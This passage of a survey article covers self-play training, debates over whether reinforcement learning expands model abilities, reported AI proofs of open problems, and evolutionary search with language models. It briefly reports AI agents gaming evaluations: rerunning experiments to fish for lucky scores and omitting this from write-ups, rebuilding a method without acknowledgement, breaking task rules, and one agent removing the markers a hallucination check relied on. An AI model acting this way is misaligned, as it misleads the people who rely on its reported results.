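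After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version proved in four attempts at each. This shows how much a small model can gain from practice, but the conditions were very unequal. The small model made about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds and trained on its successes, while the large model had no training on these theorems.

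### What the guide and the targets contributed

Removing the guide lowered the asymptote from 67.1% to 65.5%. The guide therefore kept the tasks from degenerating, but its effect on the final result was modest. The asymptote estimates vary by about 1.1 points when the researchers fit the curve to random halves of the data.

The target theorems mattered more than the guide. Removing only the guide left most of the system's advantage over plain reinforcement learning in place. When the researchers also stopped showing the proposer the unproved targets, the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning. The proposer still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but they were useless for proving the targets. Most of the benefit therefore depended on knowing which theorems to work towards, and people had chosen those theorems.

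Freezing the proposer kept its theorems from degenerating, but the solver soon learned to prove them all. This setup performed better than plain reinforcement learning but worse than training the proposer without a guide.

The solver's training method could also stop the loop. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, its proofs became almost identical across attempts. It then proved each theorem in either all eight attempts or none, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. Without rewards the proposer could not learn, and the system ended up no better than CISPO alone.

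There is some evidence that the proposer's theorems worked as stepping stones. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target became suitable for training. We would expect this pattern if the theorems helped, but it might also appear if the solver was improving for other reasons.

The list of human inputs is long:

- The target theorems come from a collection of human mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, which software translated into Lean.
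- People wrote and tuned the guide's instructions. They ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, looked for flaws and told the guide to mark those flaws down.
- The starting model had learned from human text and had further training in Lean.
- People built Lean and its proof checker.

GPT-5 mini removed theorems that seemed impossible to prove, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples to teach the guide the right format for its scores. The guide did not learn during the run, but Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need one that does, because the kind of task that helps the solver will change as the solver improves.

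### No growth in what there is to learn

Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the plateaus, which is that a loop can keep producing new tasks without giving the solver more to learn. They tested this in a small self-play experiment modelled on *Absolute Zero* by estimating the tasks' epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from them. They argue that epiplexity should rise with each iteration if the system is making lasting progress. Instead, it fluctuated sharply, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks collapsed into a few patterns.

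A second experiment compared different proposers and solvers. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than deduction or abduction tasks. As solver size increased, the measured amount rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that a large enough model memorises the tasks instead of learning their structure.

These experiments were small, and the researchers call them diagnostic. They show that learnable information failed to grow in a run that stalled, but not that this caused the stall. The measure could equally have fallen or become erratic because the tasks were repetitive. It is also new, and few others have tested it.

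The proposed solution has three parts. Improvements in the solver should carry over to the proposer and verifier, so that the tasks and checks keep up. The model's size or thinking time should grow as there is more to learn. The system should also look for outside information that matches what it currently finds difficult. Liu and colleagues describe ways to do each but did not build a system that combines them.

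### Documents, search engines and judges

Some systems already use outside information. In Liu and colleagues' SPICE, the proposer bases tasks on a collection of documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver from the same base model, and both use a search engine. The proposer writes questions that take one or more searches to answer. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it writes questions with more steps.

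Documents can supply facts that the model never learned, which R-Diverse's penalty for repetition cannot do, but they also reintroduce human input. *Dr. Zero* uses no human-written training questions or answers, but if its search engine returns pages that people wrote, the system depends on human writing throughout training as well as during pretraining.

A fixed collection of documents may also only delay the plateau. Liu and colleagues argue that a system drawing on one will eventually do little more than train on it. They suggest that the proposer study the solver's failures and search for material that addresses them. They acknowledge that this is hard, since the model has to recognise what it does not know and work out how to search for it.

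Even with outside material, checking answers remains a problem. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, where no answer is objectively correct. Newer projects extend self-play toward such tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge together with the proposer and the solver.

A judge that learns inside the loop can drift, so some systems occasionally bring in correct answers to recalibrate it. Bailey and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that perfect checking may not be necessary because people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they can check their own solutions only imperfectly. But people also get corrections from the world and from each other, which a closed loop does not provide.

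### How long the improvement lasted

The runs are hard to compare exactly, because a training step means something different in each system. R-Zero's models peaked after 15 to 45 steps. R-Diverse was still improving when its runs ended after five iterations, or 75 steps of solver training. After 200 steps, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in *Absolute Zero* were still getting better at the kinds of task they practised, while the smallest model had levelled off.

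The strictly filtered runs of Pu and colleagues stalled but did not collapse. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was contributing new problems, then improved more slowly by reusing stored tasks until it stopped improving at about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training data, mainly because so few were of suitable difficulty. Loosening the filter did not help. The researchers suggest periodically adding outside tasks.

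Self-Guided Self-Play kept improving the longest, through 200 rounds and more than 6 billion word fragments of generated text. The curve fitted to its results still levels off at 67.1% of the 3,323 theorems, which would leave about 1,100 without a proof. Some of those may be impossible to prove because of translation errors that the filters missed.

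## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what human text taught

The higher scores in *Absolute Zero* could reflect new abilities or more reliable use of old ones. A base model may already answer a hard question correctly once in a hundred attempts, and training could simply make those correct answers more common. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which explanation is right, mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

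### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Under pass@256, a problem counts as solved even if 255 of the attempts fail, so researchers use it as a rough measure of what a model can solve at all.

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

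pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

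Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and training makes the model much better at A but worse at B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Before training, 256 attempts were almost certain to include a solution to B. Afterwards they include one only 23% of the time.

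### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models and started the dispute. They compared how well base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions trained by reinforcement learning solved mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models had usually overtaken them by the time k reached the tens or hundreds.

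One run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821:

| Training steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@256, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the practised problems but by only 3 on new ones. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

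Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They also tested a model trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions as training data. It beat its base model at every k, so the ceiling was not a property of the small model itself. They attribute the ceiling to the enormous number of possible texts, which means a language model with random parameters would never produce a correct solution by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from a pretrained model, and the attempts it learns from stay close to what that model already tends to write. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because Go offers far fewer options at each turn.

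The evidence that reinforcement learning fails to expand the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it shrinks that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) marginally above the base model's on new problems. Lucky guesses also inflate this measure in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach a pass@256 of 23%. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning in five cases out of six. The same pattern appeared in programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

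Some replies have been too limited to settle the matter. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models, but it tested only up to 16 attempts per problem (k = 16), and base models often need more to catch up. Other researchers argue that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer, carefully controlled training expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as their run went on, but they left open what a much larger run would do.

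### Problems with no successful attempt

There is a mechanical reason why ordinary training might stall at the edge of a model's abilities. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a weight of

(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training favours the successes. If all 8 fail, every weight is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts produces a useful group less than 1% of the time.

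Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this point. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find problems at or just beyond its limit. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the model trained on the solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5.

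The base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

A few examples had a large effect, but they came from outside the model. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from the curriculum's, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The teacher was another AI system, though, so the new material did not have to come directly from people.

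Cai and colleagues also obtained mixed results. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Llama 3.1's pass@256 on one set of 500 problems from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%. The effect evidently depends on the model. It may also depend on the test conditions, since a base model that rarely puts its answer in the required format will look less capable than it is.

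### A gain that comes from a few choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which parts of an RL-trained model's output account for its better scores. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems and compared the word fragment each model rated most likely at each step. The base model wrote each fragment unless the two models' choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. In those cases, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This hybrid recovered about 90% of the trained model's gain in accuracy over the base model.

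The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Later word choices contributed more, and no simple rule could imitate them. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy to 4.5%. About three quarters of the textual changes in the successful answers examined were ordinary changes of wording.

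Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes a model favour its most probable responses more strongly, by using a sampling method that does this with a base model. The method helped on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. If reinforcement learning does work by making existing solutions more frequent, it must favour the correct ones in particular, which requires information from the checker.

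With many attempts, the hybrid did better than the model that supplied its key choices:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model had learned useful choices but lost variety, while the hybrid kept much of the base model's variety. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

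### What pass@k can decide

Pass@k can show whether training lets a model solve more problems within a given number of attempts, but not that the base model could never have produced a solution. If the base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

More attempts would not remove the difficulty. A language model that samples from its full range of options gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem that has a written solution. Before training, AlphaGo Zero would likewise eventually play any legal sequence of moves. But a player who chooses at random among 30 moves will produce a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries, and nobody would say that this player already knows how to play it. Whether an ability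 counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are practical.

Making a rare success reliable can also put longer tasks within reach. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to write a proof. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, but at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. Training that raised reliability this much would give the model the ability to write the proof, even if it taught the model no new steps.

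### Results that were new to everyone

The pass@k experiments use problems that people have already solved. Open problems are a better test of whether reinforcement learning can go beyond human knowledge, because no text contains their answers.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces the research group's collection of unsolved problems, cites work on this unit distance problem as a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

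By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain determinant calculated from it is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

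In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions in special cases. Lean certificates accompany 42%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

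A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, the goal of Schaul's imaginary closed system, followed on 20 November. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it while working with internal Claude models. Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question that *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes as a warm-up for the most famous problem in computer science. OpenAI then released its own proof, and both proofs have versions in Lean. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have similar formulas. For a table with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As tables grow, the number of arithmetic steps needed for the determinant grows only polynomially, but no polynomial number of steps is enough for the permanent.

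To measure the overall pace, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade, which doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

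These results refute the claim that a system taught on human text is limited to what humans already know, but they don't show that such a system could do without the text. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

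Other proofs depart further from what people had tried. One in the October release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions by the right kind of formula, but the model's proof does not need such a definition. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so some of the models' work already builds on their own discoveries. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 solutions could do many new things with them.

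### What is public about the models

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, and the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, although the zeta proof did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten problems, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts at them. It said that an internal version of Astra had produced an earlier set of ten results. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten of those solutions would cost about $2,000 at public prices.

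Much less is public about how the models were trained. The named models belong to families of general-purpose language models, so they started from human text. Outsiders cannot tell how much of their mathematical ability came from that text, from problems people wrote, from problems the models set themselves in Lean, or from longer thinking on each question. The discoveries don't settle the pass@k dispute because nobody outside the companies can run the matching base models 256 times on the same problems.

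### Inventing a training method

AI systems did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent a machine learning method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this method. Each was given 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, without internet access, and asked to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one.

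On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure was 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding the parts that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In the full report by Owen (2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

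Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several bad results, and its final main change contributed little. Neither matched the original. In a further experiment, Fable 5 fell short even with the text of the paper. These failures suggest that a lack of new ideas was only part of the problem, because knowing the right idea was not enough to make it work.

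### Exact checks and clear questions

Much of the difference comes from how the two fields check results. A proof checker needs little computation and returns the same result every time, so rerunning it will never make a bad proof pass. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes a lot of computation, and the score varies randomly between runs. An agent searching for high scores will therefore sometimes pick a method that scored well by chance but is no better. Program search, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also works best when a program can score each candidate reliably.

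However, the October papers are the more selective record. They present the successes from about 4,000 problems, while Epoch AI's test used a single invention. If each agent had the same 9% chance of success on that test, both would fail 82% of the time. The test shows that these agents could not reliably invent a good training method, but not how often they would succeed across hundreds of such tasks.

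People have also already done much of the thinking behind an open problem. They have judged the question worth asking and stated it precisely enough that a proof would settle it. Thomas Bloom, who built an online list of Erdős's problems, worked out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). For its own collection, Epoch AI chose unsolved problems for which a program could check any proposed solution. People also chose the overall goal in the training-method test, but the agents had to decide which smaller questions were worth an expensive experiment.

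Good questions can also run out. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI systems are using up fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising directions.

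## Evolutionary search for diversity

A mathematician who poses an open problem has already decided what to look for, but often nobody knows which intermediate steps will lead to something valuable. Evolutionary algorithms make altered copies of existing solutions and keep the better ones. Some also keep solutions that are merely different, because a poor but unusual solution may lead to a good one.

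### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Suppose robots have to find the exit of a maze, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the ones that finish closest to it. If a dead end lies just across a wall from the exit, the robots will soon crowd into it. The real route first leads away from the exit, so a robot that starts along it gets a worse score. Researchers call this kind of scoring deceptive.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the exit. It looks at the place x where a robot finishes and measures how far this is from the k nearest places where other robots have finished, including earlier robots stored in an archive:

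novelty(x) = (distance to nearest + … + distance to kth nearest) / k

Suppose the exit is at (5, 10) and three robots have finished in and around the dead end, at (5, 9), (5, 8) and (4, 9). Robot A then finishes at (5, 9) and robot B at (0, 5). A is 1 unit from the exit and B is 7.1 units away, so a search for the exit keeps A. Novelty search scores each robot by its average distance to the k nearest earlier finishing points. With k = 3, A scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 and B scores 5.96, so novelty search keeps B.

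In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3. The walls helped, because a robot that keeps finishing somewhere new in an enclosed maze will eventually reach the exit. When they opened the outer wall, robots could be rewarded endlessly for wandering away from the maze, and most of the advantage disappeared. Lehman and Stanley also chose to measure novelty by where a robot finished. If they had counted turns instead, a robot could have been rewarded for spinning on the spot.

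### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search takes no account of quality. Quality-diversity search looks for a large collection of solutions that are both good and different. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015:

1. People choose behaviour descriptors, which are measurable ways for solutions to differ, and a fitness function, which scores quality.
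2. They divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. This produces a grid of cells, and they place some starting solutions in it.
3. The program picks a stored solution and varies it.
4. It tests the new solution to find its fitness and its cell.
5. If the cell is empty, or the new solution beats the one already there, the program stores the new solution. It then returns to step 3.

Solutions compete only within a cell. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compares this to nature, where ants would not exist if they had to outrun cheetahs.

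Here is a small archive of walking robots. The descriptors are height and number of legs, and the fitness is speed in metres per minute:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs | 3 | empty | 5 |
| Four legs | 6 | empty | empty |

Three of the six cells are occupied, so coverage is 50%. The QD-score, which measures quality and diversity together, is the sum of the fitness values in the archive: 3 + 5 + 6 = 14.

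The program varies the short four-legged robot and gets a medium one with a speed of 4. It stores the new robot because its cell is empty, even though the robot is slower than its parent. A second variation produces a short four-legged robot with a speed of 5, which is discarded because the one already stored has a speed of 6. A third produces a tall two-legged robot with a speed of 7, which replaces the stored one with a speed of 5. Coverage is now 67% and the QD-score is 3 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 20. In a search for the single fastest robot, there would have been no reason to keep the medium robot with a speed of 4, even if its descendants might eventually have been the fastest.

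A fixed grid can fill up. If no robot can exceed 10 metres per minute, the QD-score cannot exceed 60, and once a robot in each of the six cells reaches that speed, no new robot can enter the grid. A robot that learned to swim would have to compete for one of the six walking cells. A finer grid would only delay the point at which it fills. The evolutionary activity statistics used in artificial life have a similar weakness, because people must choose in advance what to count.

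### Language models as the source of variation

Early versions of these algorithms varied solutions at random. This works poorly for computer programs, because most random edits break them. Edits made by a language model trained on a great deal of human code usually produce programs that run, and they tend to follow ideas that programmers have found worth trying. Human knowledge therefore guides every variation the model makes, even if nobody supplies an example during the search.

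*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a search adds to what the model can write unaided. It used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash. One tactic is to scatter copies of an instruction that kills any process that runs it. The descriptors were the number of parallel processes a warrior started and how much memory it used. At each moment, the fitness function divided points among the surviving warriors. If one of two warriors crashed halfway through a battle, it earned 0.5 and the survivor earned 1.5.

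Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in a single attempt each beat 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. Sets of eight attempts together beat 22.1%. The researchers then ran MAP-Elites against each human warrior separately, with 1,000 variations per run, and the resulting warriors together beat 89.1%. The model's knowledge made the search practical, but most of the wins came from repeated testing in the simulator. The evolved warriors were narrow specialists, each beating or tying only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

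Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied the same combination to mathematics and engineering. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. Gemini models, prompted with high-scoring earlier programs, then propose edits, and a database partly based on MAP-Elites stores the results. Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

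The Darwin Gödel Machine uses evolutionary search to improve coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent in its archive consists of a fixed language model and the code that controls how the model uses tools and organises its work. The system picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and has it rewrite its own code after looking at tasks it failed. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that 80 rounds raised the score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's parameters never changed, so the gains came from making better use of its existing abilities. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools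 they had not run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

Later systems extend both lines of work. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) lists the Huxley–Gödel Machine and HyperAgents among systems in which the improved agent makes the next round of improvements. It also lists ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs with fewer trials.

### An archive without a grid

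Dharna and colleagues removed the fixed grid in the quality-diversity version of Foundation-Model Self-Play, so nobody chooses descriptors or a number of cells in advance. Two populations of programs compete, and GPT-4o writes new members for each. As in R-Diverse, the system represents each program as a list of numbers, which it uses to find a new program's nearest neighbours in the archive. GPT-4o then judges whether the new program is really different. If it is, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the new program must beat its nearest neighbour to take its place.

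They tested this on Car Tag, in which a fast car that turns slowly chases a slower but nimbler opponent for up to 1,000 steps. Each run started with one simple human-written program per side and produced 250 programs for each side. The programs used methods from many parts of computer science, including tree search, genetic algorithms and statistical prediction of the opponent's path. The best pursuers matched or beat the human-designed ones.

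To compare methods, the researchers mapped all programs onto a shared grid of 625 cells and averaged fitness across the cells, counting empty ones as zero. The quality-diversity version scored highest on average. A version optimized only for winning found good programs but explored less, while one optimized only for novelty explored widely but found fewer good programs.

The differences between the methods' best individual programs could have been due to chance. Even a version in which GPT-4o rewrote programs without seeing any results produced strong pursuers. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned good control methods from textbooks and public code. If so, some of the variety in Car Tag came from the model reproducing different human inventions, and the experiment can't separate these from new discoveries.

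### Convergence and flat diversity

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an arms race would keep producing new strategies. In each round, MAP-Elites evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They started 96 runs from different human-written warriors and tested the champions against 317 other human-written warriors not used in the evolution.

The champions became better all-rounders, and one warrior from these experiments beat 80% of the human-written programs. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written warriors. But these scores also became more similar over successive rounds, even between independent runs. The code did not converge, so different programs were developing similar behaviour. Biologists call this convergent evolution, as when separate lineages evolve eyes.

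The evidence for convergence is weak. Convergence is a statistical trend across the 96 runs that does not appear in every run, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, partly because the design keeps adding to the list of opponents, so each new one makes less difference. This does not explain the similarity between separate runs, which suggests that having to beat every opponent rewards one general style of play.

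Keeping ten past champions as opponents instead of one also reduced cycling, cutting the number of rock-paper-scissors triples by 77%. Diversity within each round helped too. When the researchers merged all the MAP-Elites cells into one, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

QD-Rec showed a different sign of exhaustion. It recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies that Disney might buy, and gives a written reason for each. There is no limit to the number of possible reasons. A language model is given three earlier recommendations and writes a reason, which a second model scores and compares with its nearest neighbours. A recommendation enters the archive if it is novel or better than the closest existing one.

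In runs of 1,000 evaluations, the archive kept growing and its average quality kept rising, but diversity changed little after about the first 100. For a researcher interested in open-endedness, the archive of recommended papers reached about 730 entries. Ishida and colleagues think the later entries were new reasons in areas the archive already covered.

Their measure of diversity, the average difference between pairs of entries, would miss such novelty. If we scatter 100 points at random along a one-metre line, the average distance between two of them is about 33 centimetres, and with 700 points it is still about 33 centimetres. The later recommendations could therefore have been new even though the score stayed flat. The flat score does mean that the search had stopped spreading out, and that the growing size of the archive was a poor guide to the range it covered.

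### More models, and problems that adapt

Using several language models that make different kinds of changes can widen a search. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) ran the Core War search on four linked computers that shared their champions after each round. They compared four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic with four copies of one model and with a single model alone, giving each arrangement about 250 model calls per round.

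| Arrangement | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Adding different models filled more cells, but adding copies of the same model did not. In the mixed group, a champion received from another computer landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 9% to 35% among copies of the same model. The coverage result is more reliable than the QD-scores, because a chart caption in the paper contradicts its table and puts the four copies ahead on QD-score. All four models learned from human text, so the mixture combined several selections of human knowledge without adding a non-human source.

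*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves an archive of mathematics word problems while a model trains on them. A MAP-Elites grid sorts the problems by setting, such as science or personal life. A problem's fitness is its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. Like R-Zero's reward for its proposer, this is highest when p is one half. The same model creates new problems by moving old ones to new settings, adding irrelevant details or changing the mathematics.

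This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of harder word problems from 77.4% to 83.7%. Training on ordinary problems made from the same human-written templates lowered it to 63.4%. On MATH-500, a broader test, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

The supply of good problems showed signs of running out. Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check whether each problem had a valid question and answer. High learnability was a sign that a problem was valid before training, but a sign that it was invalid afterwards. The researchers suspect that new, correct and suitably difficult problems become harder to find as the model improves, so flawed ones make up a larger share of those that remain. A flawed problem can look learnable if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the answer key. Training rewarded the model only for solving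 problems, and the researchers propose training it to write them as well.

### Worlds with no set goal

Artificial-life researchers often set no task. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for computing time, and parasites evolved that no one had designed. *TerraLingua* replaced such programs with language-model agents, which can express inventions in far more ways. Each run started with twenty agents on a grid of 2,500 squares with scarce food. An agent could live for at most 100 steps, and the run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. The researchers ran each version of the world five times.

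In the main version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, or more than 16 full lifetimes. The agents wrote maps, plans for sharing energy and rules for working together, and later agents revised them. The longest chain of texts, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 links. In one run, after more than 2,600 steps, some agents ordered everyone to report to a command hub. Others answered with manifestos for freedom, and the orders then resumed.

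Most of the texts were repetitive and got a novelty score of zero from the model that judged them. Only about 0.4% scored medium or high. The model compared each text with everything written earlier in the run, so a high score became harder to get as the collection grew.

The experiment found a trade-off between survival, novelty and accumulation, which neither easier conditions nor encouraging creativity removed. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote almost twice as many texts each but neglected food and reproduction, and the population died out after 108 steps on average. With plentiful food and a longer memory, populations lasted 419 steps and a larger share of texts was highly novel, but the agents built on one another's work less. Populations whose agents couldn't read existing texts survived longest, at 2,251 steps, but their chains of texts stayed short. The experiment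 also limited what inventions could do, because texts could influence other agents but couldn't change the physical world.

Other projects search for interesting worlds instead of populating one. ASAL, an earlier method by Kumar and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, which represents pictures and text in the same numerical form. It adjusts a simulation's settings until its pictures match a description such as "a caterpillar". The same model can score novelty by comparing the latest picture with every earlier one:

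novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier picture)

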